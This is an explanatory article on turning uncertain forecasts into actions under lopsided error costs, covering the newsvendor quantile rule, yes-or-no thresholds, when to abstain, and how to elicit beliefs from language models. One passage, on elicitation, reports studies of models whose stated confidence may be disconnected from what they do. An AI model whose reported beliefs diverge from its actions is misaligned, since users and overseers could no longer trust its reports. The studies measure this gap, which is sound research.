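# Turning an AI system's uncertain beliefs into actions when error costs are lopsided

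## What does an AI system need besides a forecast before it can act?

Before it can act, an AI system needs a judgment of how good or bad each outcome would be, as well as a forecast of how likely each one is. The standard advice in decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain, is to combine the two. The judgment of good and bad matters for language models because they now place orders, recommend treatments and answer questions on people's behalf. It matters most when one kind of error is much worse than the opposite kind.

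For example, an agent might have to place a single advance order of meals for an event. It expects 100 guests, and its uncertainty follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 30. This means turnout has about a two-in-three chance of falling between 70 and 130, and about a 95% chance of falling between 40 and 160. Each missing meal costs the organizer 9 units of currency, and each surplus meal costs 1.

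The right order is well above 100, even though 100 is the best single guess of the turnout. The bell curve is symmetrical, so turnout exceeds 100 about half the time, and an order of 100 would then leave somebody hungry. Shortages and surpluses would be equally frequent and on average equally large, but a shortage is nine times as bad per meal. There is a roughly even chance that a guest eats the 101st meal, which saves 9, and a roughly even chance that it is thrown away, which wastes 1, so it is worth ordering. The same is true of the 102nd meal and many after it, although each further meal is slightly less likely to be eaten. The order should stop at the point where one more meal would, on average, waste more than it saves.

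Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide in the morning how many newspapers to stock. Francis Edgeworth worked on a version of it in 1888, about how much cash a bank should keep for withdrawals.

### What is likely

The agent's uncertainty about the turnout is a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. A point forecast ("100 guests") replaces the distribution with a single number, such as its mean or median. The mean is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The median is a middle value, with at least a 50% chance that the outcome is at or below it and at least a 50% chance that it is at or above it. The two are equal on a bell curve but can differ on other distributions. Suppose a different event has 80 local guests who are certain to attend and a coach party of 200 with a one-in-ten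 chance of turning up. The mean is again 100, but the median is 80, and a turnout of 100 is impossible. This event has the same expected attendance as one whose turnout follows a bell curve centred on 100, but it would be odd to cater for them in the same way.

A quantile is more useful for ordering because it converts a tolerance for running short into a number of meals. It is the value that the outcome stays below with a given probability, so the median is the 50 percent quantile. For the original event, the 84 percent quantile is about 130, so an agent that ordered 130 meals would run short at about one such event in six.

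Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves that an agent seeking the best average result can discard its observations once it has the distribution over the unknown quantity. The guest list, the weather and last year's attendance matter only through their effect on that distribution. An agent that instead wants a result it can count on with, say, 95 percent probability needs only a suitably chosen set of outcomes, and it then prepares for the worst case in that set.

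The distribution may be wrong. A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, it rains on 70 percent of the days for which a calibrated forecaster announces a 70 percent chance of rain. For a quantity like turnout, attendance should exceed the forecaster's 84 percent quantile at about 16 of every 100 events. The survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) presents calibration as an answer to the question of how to interpret a predicted probability when only outcomes can be observed.

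A predictor can be perfectly calibrated without being accurate, though the two are easily confused. Simeone gives the example of a predictor that ignores all the evidence and always reports the overall frequency. A caterer who used it would plan for the same spread of guests at a wedding as at a board meeting, yet over many events the stated probabilities would match how often each turnout occurred.

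### How bad each error is

The system also needs a loss function, a rule that gives the cost of each action under each outcome. In the meal example, if the agent orders 100 meals and 110 guests arrive, the cost is 90; if 90 arrive, it is 10. The expected cost of an action is the average of its costs, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes, and the usual advice is to pick the action with the lowest expected cost.

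Some problems are stated in rewards rather than costs, but rewards can be converted into costs without changing the decision. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) does this by taking the payoff of the best available action for each outcome and subtracting the payoff of the action in question. The difference is the cost of having chosen wrongly. The unit doesn't matter either. Costs of 900 and 100 per meal would lead to the same order as costs of 9 and 1, because the choice depends on the cost ratio (the cost of one kind of error divided by the cost of the opposite kind), which is nine in both cases.

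The losses from errors need not be measured in money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains a classic way to measure how much someone cares about something by looking at the gambles they would accept. Suppose a traveler ranks Amsterdam lowest, Bangkok in the middle and Cardiff highest, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. Then Bangkok sits three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on that traveler's scale. The method gives only relative distances, which are all that choosing an action requires.

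Two people can agree on the facts and rightly act differently because they weigh the possible errors differently. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about emergency triage, the decision whether to send a patient to the emergency department. Suppose two clinicians both think a patient has a 20 percent chance of needing emergency care. The first regards a missed emergency as ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral. If an unnecessary referral counts as a loss of 1, sending the patient has an expected loss of 0.8 (an 80 percent chance of losing 1) and keeping the patient at home has an expected loss of 2 (a 20 percent chance of losing 10), so this clinician refers the patient. The second works at a remote clinic where every transfer ties up the only ambulance, and puts the ratio at two. Sending the patient still has an expected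 loss of 0.8, but keeping the patient at home now has an expected loss of 0.4, so this clinician does not refer. Another blood test might lead both clinicians to the same action, but they would still disagree about how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues note that hospital protocols for stroke and sepsis deliberately tolerate false alarms in order to miss fewer real cases. A system that recommends an action with no stated weights for these errors also makes a trade-off between them, but nobody can see which one. This makes its failures hard to diagnose. If a triage system sends too few patients to hospital, it may be bad at recognizing emergencies, or it may recognize them well but give too little weight to missing one. The first fault calls for better medical inference and the second for different priorities, but a record of the system's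 default recommendations can't show which fault it has.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues built test cases to examine how a model responds when a cost is missing. In one, a 27-year-old student has passed none of nine first-year courses, and the model must decide whether to offer academic support. In the complete version, unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000. The incomplete version replaces the cost of unnecessary support with a remark that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. The correct response to the incomplete version is to report a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision.

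The logic is sound even for a student so plainly in trouble. At a 95 percent chance of dropping out, support would still be the wrong choice if offering it needlessly cost more than 19,000. A human adviser would rightly reply that 45 minutes of tutoring costs far less than that, but the adviser would be supplying the missing figure from general knowledge. Whether a system should fill such gaps by itself depends on how much costs differ among the people it serves. They probably differ little for tutoring and a good deal for emergency care.

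Minimizing expected cost is one possible principle for choosing an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility, the same idea stated in terms of value, as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. It sets out four challenges to the theory: unbounded value, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Minimizing the long-run average cost is hard to argue against for an organizer who caters an event every week, but an organizer whom one disastrous evening would bankrupt has reason to order more meals. The loss function can account for part of that concern by assigning a larger loss to the fiftieth missing meal than to the first. Expected utility theory and its rivals disagree about whether it can account for all of it.

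### How much, whether, and whether to answer at all

The meal order is a "how much" decision. The agent chooses a number, which can be too high or too low by any amount, and larger errors are worse. Staffing a shift and budgeting time for a repair are decisions of the same kind. The agent needs a probability distribution over the quantity needed, and the best choice is one of that distribution's quantiles.

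In a yes-or-no decision, such as triage or the case of the struggling student, the agent either acts or holds back, and the only belief it needs is the probability that some event will happen. Acting when the event does not happen is a false positive, and holding back when it does is a false negative. The costs of these two errors determine the decision threshold, which is the probability above which acting has a lower expected cost than holding back. The clinicians in the example had thresholds on either side of 20 percent. The two kinds of decision are closely related, since an order for meals amounts to a series of yes-or-no decisions about whether to buy one more.

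The remaining kind arises when a system can decline to answer. The uncertain event is then whether the system's own answer is correct. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza et al., 2026) uses a scoring rule that, at one setting, gives 0.15 for a correct answer, −0.85 for a wrong one and zero for "I don't know". A model that is 80 percent sure of its answer should say "I don't know", because answering would lose 0.05 on average. If it is 90 percent sure, answering would gain 0.05 on average, so it should answer. On an ordinary exam that gives zero for both a wrong answer and a blank, any chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile.

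Abstaining also has a downside, because a model that refuses every question makes no errors but is useless. Simeone treats abstention as another possible action and offers two ways to score it: by a fixed penalty, or by the result that the system's replacement, such as a person or a larger model, eventually achieves. The second is more realistic but harder to calculate, because the system must estimate how well its replacement will do. Real tasks also mix kinds of action. For example, a diagnostic system may be able to declare a disease present, declare it absent, or defer to a doctor.

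### Finding out what a language model believes

Unlike a weather model, which produces probabilities by design, a language model produces text, so someone has to extract its belief, a step known as elicitation. The simplest method is to ask the model for a probability. In the triage study, Yamin and colleagues asked each model how likely it was that a patient needed emergency care, in a query that mentioned no costs or actions. They asked for the recommendation in a separate query so that the probability would reflect the patient's condition and not a decision the model was already leaning toward. Answers vary from one run to the next, so in the student example the researchers averaged five of them. For answer-or-abstain decisions, Terven and colleagues showed the model a candidate answer, asked whether it was correct, and compared the probabilities the model gave to "True" and "False" as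 the next word.

When the forecast is of a quantity, the system needs a whole distribution, which is usually estimated by sampling the model repeatedly. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, had a model continue a series of numbers 100 times and summarized the draws by their mean, median and quantiles. A caterer could ask a model for the turnout 100 times, sort the replies from lowest to highest, and use the 84th as an estimate of the 84 percent quantile. Repeated sampling is slow, but the same researchers found that small predictors trained on the model's internal activations could recover much of the distribution without it. Both methods describe the spread of the model's replies, which matches the spread of actual turnouts only if the model is well calibrated.

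Sampling several answers from a model seems to be worth the extra computation in most cases. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) found that combining several samples usually gave a steadier signal than one self-reported confidence score. On CoQA, a reading-comprehension dataset, the single score did better for some models. When a model is nearly always right, a few stray samples can make its measured confidence too low.

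The probability a model states might be just another piece of text, unconnected to what the model does next, as Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested models that reported doubt and answered anyway. In strong models, stated probabilities and behavior seem fairly well linked. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave each model 16 differently worded questions and decisions about the same case, then inferred the single degree of belief that best explained its responses. One plainly stated probability had over 90 percent of the inferred belief's predictive power in the best models, but was a much poorer guide in weak ones.

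*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) gives similar evidence from inside a model, Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained less often when the researchers artificially raised its internal confidence signal, and more often when they lowered it. They also found that both the confidence a model states in words and the probabilities it gives to its possible answers capture only part of that signal. An agent's reported distribution over guests is therefore best treated as an imperfect measurement of its belief.

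## Which action has the lowest expected cost?

If costs are proportional to the size of the error, an agent can use the two unit costs alone to calculate which quantile to order and what threshold to use in a yes-or-no decision. Both rules come from comparing the gain from one more step with the loss.

### How much to order

Let c_under be the cost of each missing unit, which is 9 in the meal example, and c_over the cost of each surplus unit, which is 1. Suppose the agent has settled on q meals. One more saves c_under if turnout exceeds q and wastes c_over otherwise, so it is worth ordering as long as

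c_under × P(turnout > q) > c_over × P(turnout ≤ q).

As q rises, the left side shrinks and the right side grows, so the agent should keep adding meals until the two sides are equal. If F(q) stands for the probability that turnout is at or below q, they are equal when c_under × (1 − F(q)) = c_over × F(q), which rearranges to

F(q) = c_under / (c_under + c_over).

Operations researchers call the fraction on the right the critical fractile, and the order q that satisfies the equation is the cost-weighted quantile. For the meals, the fraction is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. The 0.9 quantile of a bell curve lies 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so the agent should order 100 + 1.28 × 30, or about 138 meals.

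Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, derive the expected costs for a bell curve. The best order costs (c_under + c_over) × σ × φ(z) on average, where σ is the standard deviation, z is the number of standard deviations between the mean and the order, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. Here that is 10 × 30 × 0.1755, or about 53. An order at the mean costs 10 × 30 × 0.399, or about 120. The same reasoning gives the cost of other orders:

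| Meals ordered | Chance of running short | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 120 |
| 120 | 25% | 65 |
| 130 | 16% | 55 |
| 138 | 10% | 53 |
| 150 | 5% | 56 |
| 200 | under 0.1% | 100 |

The expected cost changes little near the best order, so an agent that misses it by ten meals loses almost nothing. Ordering 100 meals, the expected turnout, costs much more on average than the best order. Even ordering 200 has a lower expected cost than ordering 100.

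About 40 of the 53 comes from waste. An organizer who follows the rule will have about 40 uneaten meals at an average event, so anyone who looks only at the leftovers will think the agent orders too much.

The rule can also lead to an order below the mean. A newsvendor who buys papers at 5 and sells them at 7 loses 2 in profit on each missed sale and 5 on each unsold copy, so the right quantile is 2/7, or about 29 percent. If demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, the vendor should stock 39 papers. The rule also works in reverse, from an order to the error costs it implies. An organizer who insists on having enough food at 95 percent of events is ordering as if a missing meal were 19 times as bad as a surplus one, because 0.95/0.05 = 19.

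On a bell curve, the safety margin is a multiple of the standard deviation, so an agent should not use the same margin for every event. In *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (1969, reprinted 2001), Granger suggested adding a constant to the forecast as a useful though imperfect way to allow for lopsided costs. Christoffersen and Diebold point out that a constant is optimal only if the uncertainty is constant too. When uncertainty is unusually low, a fixed margin can be worse than none. Suppose the agent adds its usual 38 meals for a board dinner where the standard deviation is only 5. The expected cost is about 38, nearly all from wasted meals, compared with 20 for ordering the mean and 9 for ordering the correct 106.

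### Pinball loss

Dividing both unit costs by their sum turns 9 and 1 into 0.9 and 0.1 without changing any decision. Statisticians call the rescaled cost pinball loss. At level τ, each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast costs τ, and each unit by which it falls short costs 1 − τ. Plotted against the error, the loss is a V with one arm steeper than the other, unless τ is one half. In *Quantile regression 40 years on*, Koenker (2017) differentiates the expected loss and gets F(q) = τ, which is the ordering rule in different notation. When τ is one half, the best forecast is therefore the median.

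Edgeworth's 1888 work already contained solutions of this kind. *Regression Quantiles* (Koenker and Bassett, 1978) extended them to forecasts that depend on other variables, such as the day of the week or the number of invitations, by choosing the line that minimizes total pinball loss over past observations. A line fitted with τ = 0.9 has about 90 percent of the observations below it, so it gives a 90 percent quantile that changes with those variables.

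A designer can therefore build an ordering system by estimating the whole distribution and reading off the quantile that matches the costs, or by training a model on pinball loss to output the order directly. Direct training is simpler, but it builds the cost ratio into the model, so the designer has to retrain it if the price of a meal changes. With the whole distribution, the designer only has to read off a different quantile.

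Researchers also use pinball loss for problems that don't involve placing an order. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how well a language model can score on a benchmark for a given amount of pre-training computation. They fitted the 98 percent quantile, using a smoothed pinball loss, because an average over existing models would have mixed good training recipes with poor ones. Choosing that quantile amounts to penalizing an estimate that is too low 49 times as heavily as one that is equally far too high. At 10^24 arithmetic operations, they estimated an attainable accuracy of 0.54 on a set of hard mathematics problems.

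### When the mean is the right order

The mean is the best choice if the cost of an error is proportional to its square. For any distribution with a finite variance, the expected squared error of an order q is the variance plus (mean − q)². The variance doesn't depend on q, so the expected cost is lowest when q equals the mean. Under squared loss, being 20 meals out is four times as bad as being 10 meals out, and a shortage is as bad as a surplus of the same size. Few caterers have costs like that, and Granger thought that costs in economics and management were unlikely to be quadratic and would often be lopsided.

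With proportional costs, the mean can still be the right choice if the probability of an outcome at or below it happens to equal the critical fractile. On a bell curve that probability is one half, so the mean is right only when the two errors cost the same. On a skewed distribution, the mean is right at a different cost ratio.

Repair times, for example, often have a long right tail. Suppose the time for a certain repair follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, with a median of 60 minutes and a standard deviation of 1 for the logarithm. A few very long jobs pull the mean up to about 99 minutes, and about 69 percent of repairs finish within that time. Booking the mean is therefore the best choice if each minute of overrun costs 0.69/0.31, or about 2.2 times, as much as a minute of idle time. If the two cost the same, the manager should book 60 minutes,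 far less than the mean. If an overrun minute costs nine times as much, the manager should book 216 minutes.

So a manager who knows the costs exactly but receives only the figure "99 minutes" cannot work out the right booking. In *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions* (1999), Granger concluded that forecasts based on the mean are optimal only in a very limited class of situations, and that forecasters generally need to provide the whole distribution.

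### When costs are not proportional to the error

Real costs often grow faster than the error. A few missing meals may mean smaller portions, while fifty may mean a public apology and refunds. The marginal argument still works, but the cost of one more missing meal depends on how many are already missing, so the agent has to consider both how likely turnout is to exceed the order and by how much.

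One way to model this is to square the errors and weight the two sides differently. The best order is then an expectile, a quantity that Newey and Powell (1987), in *Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation and Testing*, used for regression because it behaves much like a quantile and is much simpler to calculate. A quantile balances the probability of a shortage against the probability of a surplus. An expectile balances their average sizes. If the squared shortage has nine times the weight of the squared surplus, the best order satisfies

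9 × (average shortage) = 1 × (average surplus),

where both averages run over all events and an event with no shortage counts as zero. For the original event the solution is about 126 meals. That is fewer than 138, although the weights are still nine to one, because squaring also makes large surpluses expensive. An agent given a ratio of "nine to one" needs to know what the ratio applies to.

Another model is LINEX loss, short for "linear-exponential". Hal Varian introduced it in the 1970s in a study of property assessment, and Arnold Zellner applied it to estimation and prediction more generally in 1986. If x is the turnout minus the order, the loss is proportional to

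e^(kx) − kx − 1,

where k sets how lopsided the loss is. When k is positive, the loss grows roughly exponentially with a shortage and roughly linearly with a surplus. Take k = 0.05. A shortage of 10 meals is then only 1.4 times as bad as a surplus of 10, but a shortage of 100 is about 36 times as bad as a surplus of 100. This seems closer to how an organizer would feel than a fixed ratio.

To find the best order, set the derivative of the expected loss to zero. This requires the average of e^(kx) to equal 1. For a bell curve that average is e^(k(mean − q) + k²σ²/2), so the exponent must be zero and

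q = mean + kσ²/2.

With k = 0.05 and a standard deviation of 30, the margin is 22.5 meals. It grows with the variance, whereas the margin under proportional costs grows with the standard deviation. If the standard deviation doubled to 60, the LINEX margin would quadruple to 90 meals, while the proportional-cost margin would double from 38 to 77. Under LINEX, an agent that ignored the asymmetry and ordered the mean would then have an expected loss about 20 times that of the best order.

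The LINEX formula also depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. Christoffersen and Diebold note that their solution requires a normal distribution, whereas the quantile rule for proportional costs works for any distribution. If turnout followed a lognormal distribution, the average of e^(kx) would be infinite, and so would the expected loss of every order. Anyone who uses an exponential loss is relying on the forecast's probabilities for extremely unlikely outcomes, which are usually its least reliable part.

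### Whether to act

In a yes-or-no decision, let p be the probability that the event will happen. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, where c_FP is the cost of a false positive. Holding back has an expected cost of p × c_FN, where c_FN is the cost of a false negative. Acting is cheaper when p exceeds

p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If the two errors are equally bad, the decision threshold is 50 percent. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/6, or about 17 percent, and if it is ten times as bad, to 1/11, or about 9 percent. Of the two clinicians who agreed on a 20 percent chance of an emergency, one treated a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm and the other as twice as bad, so their thresholds were about 9 and 33 percent.

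The event with 80 certain guests and a one-in-ten chance of a coach party of 200 shows how this threshold relates to the quantile rule. Suppose a missing meal costs 9 and a wasted meal costs 1. Each meal from the 81st to the 280th then has a 0.1 chance of saving 9 and a 0.9 chance of wasting 1, so it breaks even, and every order from 80 to 280 has the same expected cost of 180. If a missing meal cost 10, the agent should order 280, and if it cost 8, the agent should order 80. Choosing a quantity therefore amounts to deciding whether to cater for the coach party. At costs of 9 and 1, the threshold for catering is 1/(1 + 9), which equals the coach's chance of arriving.

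A yes-or-no decision is a special case of choosing a quantity when shortages and surpluses have different costs. Let the outcome be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let the action be 1 for acting and 0 for holding back. A false negative is then a shortage of one unit, with cost c_FN, and a false positive is a surplus of one unit, with cost c_FP. The best action is the quantile of the outcome's distribution at level c_FN/(c_FN + c_FP). Since the outcome is 0 with probability 1 − p, that quantile is 0 if 1 − p is at least c_FN/(c_FN + c_FP), and 1 otherwise. The best action therefore switches from holding back to acting at p = c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN).

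Correct decisions can also have costs and benefits. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the threshold for a cost table that covers every combination of action and outcome. c_FP then becomes the cost of acting minus the cost of holding back when the event does not happen, and c_FN becomes the cost of holding back minus the cost of acting when it does.

One of Elkan's examples is a bank deciding whether to refuse a credit card transaction. Refusing a fraudulent transaction is worth $20 to the bank because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent transaction costs its full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2 percent of the amount. For a $50 purchase, the bank should refuse if the probability of fraud is above 23 percent. For a $1,000 purchase, the threshold is below 4 percent.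 The bank should therefore refuse some large transactions that are very probably legitimate, and no single threshold would suit every purchase.

Elkan warns that people who fill in such tables often measure costs from inconsistent starting points. In the table supplied with a set of German credit data, lending to a customer who defaults cost 5, refusing a customer who would have repaid cost 1, and either correct decision cost nothing. But refusing a customer has the same effect on the bank's cash whether or not that customer would have repaid, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. This error doesn't change the decision, because under both the original table and a corrected one, the bank should lend only when the chance of default is below one in six. It does distort comparisons between groups of customers. Counting the forgone profit twice, as a cost of refusing good customers and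 again as a benefit of accepting them, would be a worse mistake. It would raise the threshold to two in seven, and the bank would lend to people it should refuse.

A designer can make a classifier account for how bad each kind of error is by changing the mix of training examples. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, keeping only one in ten of the negative examples should, in theory, make a classifier with a 50 percent threshold behave as if its threshold were 9 percent. Elkan argued that changing the mix has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods, and recommended training on the data as they are, estimating the probability and then applying the threshold. With that approach, both clinicians can also use the same triage model, each with their own threshold.

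### When there is a test

A doctor who is unsure whether to treat a patient can often order a test first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and follow the result.

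Suppose a missed disease costs 10, unnecessary treatment costs 1, and a test costs 0.1 in discomfort and risk. The test detects 90 percent of sick patients and clears 90 percent of healthy ones. If p is the probability that a patient is sick, withholding treatment has an expected cost of 10p and treating has an expected cost of 1 − p. Testing, then treating only patients who test positive, costs 0.1 for the test, plus 10 × 0.1p for missed disease and 0.1 × (1 − p) for unnecessary treatment, for a total of 0.2 + 0.9p. Testing has the lowest expected cost when p is between about 2 and 42 percent. Without a test, the doctor should switch from withholding to treating at about 9 percent. The doctor should therefore test both a patient at 5 percent, who would otherwise go untreated, and a patient at 30 percent, who would otherwise be treated.

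The calculation assumes the test has a fixed error rate. Mungan objects in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that many tests return a number, and that the best cut-off for calling the number positive depends on how likely the disease was before the test. A doctor who already suspects the disease should count a weaker result as positive. A test with an adjustable cut-off is at least as useful as the same test with a fixed cut-off, so doctors who apply the original thresholds to such tests will test too rarely.

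### Whether to answer

Suppose a system earns 1 point for a correct answer, loses λ points for a wrong one and scores zero for "I don't know". If c is its confidence that its answer is correct, answering earns c − λ(1 − c) on average, so the system should answer when

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

The yes-or-no threshold applies here too. A wrong answer is the false positive, with a cost of λ, and withholding a correct answer is the false negative, with a cost of 1. The system needs 50 percent confidence to answer if λ is 1, 75 percent if λ is 3 and 90 percent if λ is 9. Terven and colleagues' scores of 0.15 and −0.85 are equivalent to a λ of about 5.7, which puts the threshold at 85 percent.

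Abstaining often hurts the person asking, who may have to wait, pay someone else or guess. If abstaining loses r points, the system should answer when its confidence is at least (λ − r)/(1 + λ). With λ = 3, raising r from 0 to 1 lowers the required confidence from 75 to 50 percent. If r is as large as λ, the system should always answer, because a wrong answer is then no worse than abstaining.

C. K. Chow derived the classic form of this rule for pattern recognition in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). If a correct answer costs nothing, the machine should answer when its confidence is at least

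1 − (cost of abstaining / cost of an error).

A machine that reads handwritten characters might pass doubtful ones to a clerk. If a misread character costs 10 and the clerk's time costs 1, the machine should read the characters it is at least 90 percent sure of. The two formulas agree when both measure costs from the score for a correct answer. An error then costs 1 + λ and abstaining costs 1 + r, so Chow's formula gives (λ − r)/(1 + λ).

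In a choice between two answers, abstaining is useful only if it costs less than half as much as an error, because the likelier answer is wrong at most half the time.

All of these rules assume that every wrong answer is equally bad, which is often false. Consider a diagnostic system that can declare a disease present, declare it absent or refer the patient to a specialist. A missed disease costs 10, a false alarm costs 1 and a referral costs 0.5. If p is the probability that the patient has the disease, declaring it absent has an expected cost of 10p, which is less than 0.5 only when p is below 5 percent. Declaring it present has an expected cost of 1 − p, which is less than 0.5 when p is above 50 percent. The system should therefore refer a patient when it is 90 percent sure that the disease is absent, but declare the disease present when it is only 60 percent sure. A single confidence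 threshold for both answers would be wrong for at least one of them.

### Risk aversion and ruin

An objection to minimizing expected cost is that an agent doing so will accept small chances of disaster that its user would pay to avoid. A certain loss of 100 has the same expected cost as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 100,000, but someone with 50,000 in savings has good reason to consider the second worse.

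The usual reply is to include the disaster in the loss function. Suppose leaving more than 50 guests unfed would put the organizer out of business, which the organizer considers as bad as losing a further 20,000. Adding that amount to the loss function raises the best order from 138 to about 154, which reduces the chance of the disaster from about 1 in 600 to about 1 in 4,000. More generally, if each further loss matters more to a person than the last, their loss function curves upward, and minimizing its expected value leads to cautious choices.

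Lopsided costs also produce some caution without any such curve. In the meal example, turnout at the fullest tenth of events averages about 153, which is 53 above the mean. The best order also has an expected cost of 53. When each unit of surplus costs 1, the lowest achievable expected cost always equals the average of the worst cases minus the mean, and the cost ratio determines how many cases count as worst. In *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises*, Eslamimehr (2026) proves a similar identity for a company that a court temporarily bars from using a piece of software. The problem there is how much security the other side should post to compensate the company if the ban proves wrongful. In three cases built on synthetic data, the quantile rule set the security at 1.28 to 1.43 times the expected loss. Security equal to the expected loss would have left 11 to 17 percent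 of that loss uncompensated on average.

The reply is largely successful, but it has several weaknesses. One is that someone has to choose the size of the loss that stands for ruin, here 20,000, and people find it hard to put a number on an outcome they have never faced. Making the loss infinite is worse. On a bell curve every order leaves some chance of disaster, so every order would have an infinite expected cost and the agent would have no basis for choosing between them.

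Ruin also affects every later decision, so the harm a loss does depends on how close the user already is to ruin. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studied an agent that has no aversion to risk but cannot continue once its reserves run out. In one setting, the agent can either gain 1 for certain or take a gamble with a 65 percent chance of gaining 24 and a 35 percent chance of losing 30. The gamble gains 5.1 on average, but in the 30 positions nearest ruin, taking the certain 1 is the best long-run policy.

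Being close to ruin can also justify a reckless gamble. In another of Chen's settings, the agent must either lose 16 for certain or take a gamble that loses 18 on average but has a 40 percent chance of gaining 30. The agent should accept the certain loss when it is far from ruin, but gamble in the 16 positions nearest ruin, because there the certain loss would ruin it anyway. Chen found gambling next to ruin in all 69 declining environments tested.

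An expected-cost calculation that covers the whole future handles both of Chen's cases correctly, so they don't refute the principle, but they do make the principle much harder to apply. An organizer's cost ratio for meals might be nine in a good year and quite different when one bad evening would close the business. A failing business might sensibly under-order in the hope of a small turnout. An agent that learned the ratio in good times would need to know the business's current finances to apply it later.

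The most serious difficulty is that no loss function can capture some people's attitudes to risk. In a 1953 example from the economist Maurice Allais, a person first chooses between one million for certain and a gamble with an 89 percent chance of one million, a 10 percent chance of five million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The person then chooses between an 11 percent chance of one million and a 10 percent chance of five million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second. But the second choice is the first with an 89 percent chance of one million removed from both options, which cannot reverse the preference if each outcome has a fixed value.

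A defender of expected cost can say that these people are making a mistake, or that getting nothing feels worse after turning down a certain million and should count as a separate, worse outcome. The second answer makes their choices consistent with minimizing expected cost, but the loss from an outcome then depends on what else the person could have chosen. An agent could no longer learn the loss for each outcome once and reuse it when the options change.

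## What does a single reported number stand for?

The ordering rule needs a quantile, but an advisor often gives a single number, such as "about 100 guests", without saying what it represents. It could be the mean of the advisor's distribution, the median, the most likely value or a quantile that already includes a safety margin. For the original event, the distribution is a bell curve, so the mean, the median and the most likely value are all 100. For the repair described earlier, the most likely duration is 22 minutes, the median is 60 and the mean is 99. An advisor asked how long the repair will take could honestly give any of these three figures.

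*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that a forecaster who knows how the data are generated can score worse, on some error measures, than one who always gives the same number. In a simulation, three forecasters predict a volatile asset price 100,000 times. The "statistician" knows the process that generates the price and always reports the true mean. The "pessimist" always says 0.05 and the "optimist" always says 5. The statistician has the lowest squared error, but the pessimist has a slightly lower average absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist does best when each error is divided by the forecast.

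The statistician knows far more than the other two but reports the wrong feature for two of these scores. The price is so heavily skewed that its median is less than half its mean, and a statistician who reported the median would have had an average absolute error of 0.86. Gneiting concludes that anyone who requests a forecast should either disclose the score in advance or name the feature they want and use a score that suits it.

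### Which score rewards which number

A scoring function is a loss function for forecasts. A feature of a distribution is elicitable if some scoring function makes reporting that feature the only way to get the lowest expected penalty, whatever the distribution. The mean and the quantiles are elicitable, within mild limits on the distributions allowed. For the repair, the best answers under some common scores are:

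| Score | Best answer | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 99 |
| Absolute error | Median | 60 |
| Pinball loss at level 0.9 | 90 percent quantile | 216 |
| Absolute error divided by the outcome | Median, after weighting short repairs more heavily | 22 |
| Absolute error divided by the forecast | Median, after weighting long repairs more heavily | 163 |
| Full marks within 15 minutes, otherwise none | Midpoint of the likeliest half-hour | 27 |
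| Full marks for the exact minute, otherwise none | Likeliest value | 22 |

The absolute percentage error is the error divided by the outcome. In three of the business surveys that Gneiting cites, between 44 and 52 percent of respondents used it. A manager judged by this measure should forecast 22 minutes for the repair, although the repair has only a 16 percent chance of being finished by then.

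Some features of a distribution, such as the variance, are not elicitable. If the same report has the lowest expected penalty under two different distributions, it must also be the best report when a coin toss decides which distribution applies, because the expected penalty is then the average of the two. The variance fails this test. A turnout certain to be 80 has a variance of zero, and so does one certain to be 280, but a coin toss between them has a variance of 10,000. No score can therefore make the variance the best single number to report, although a score can reward a forecaster for reporting the mean and the variance together.

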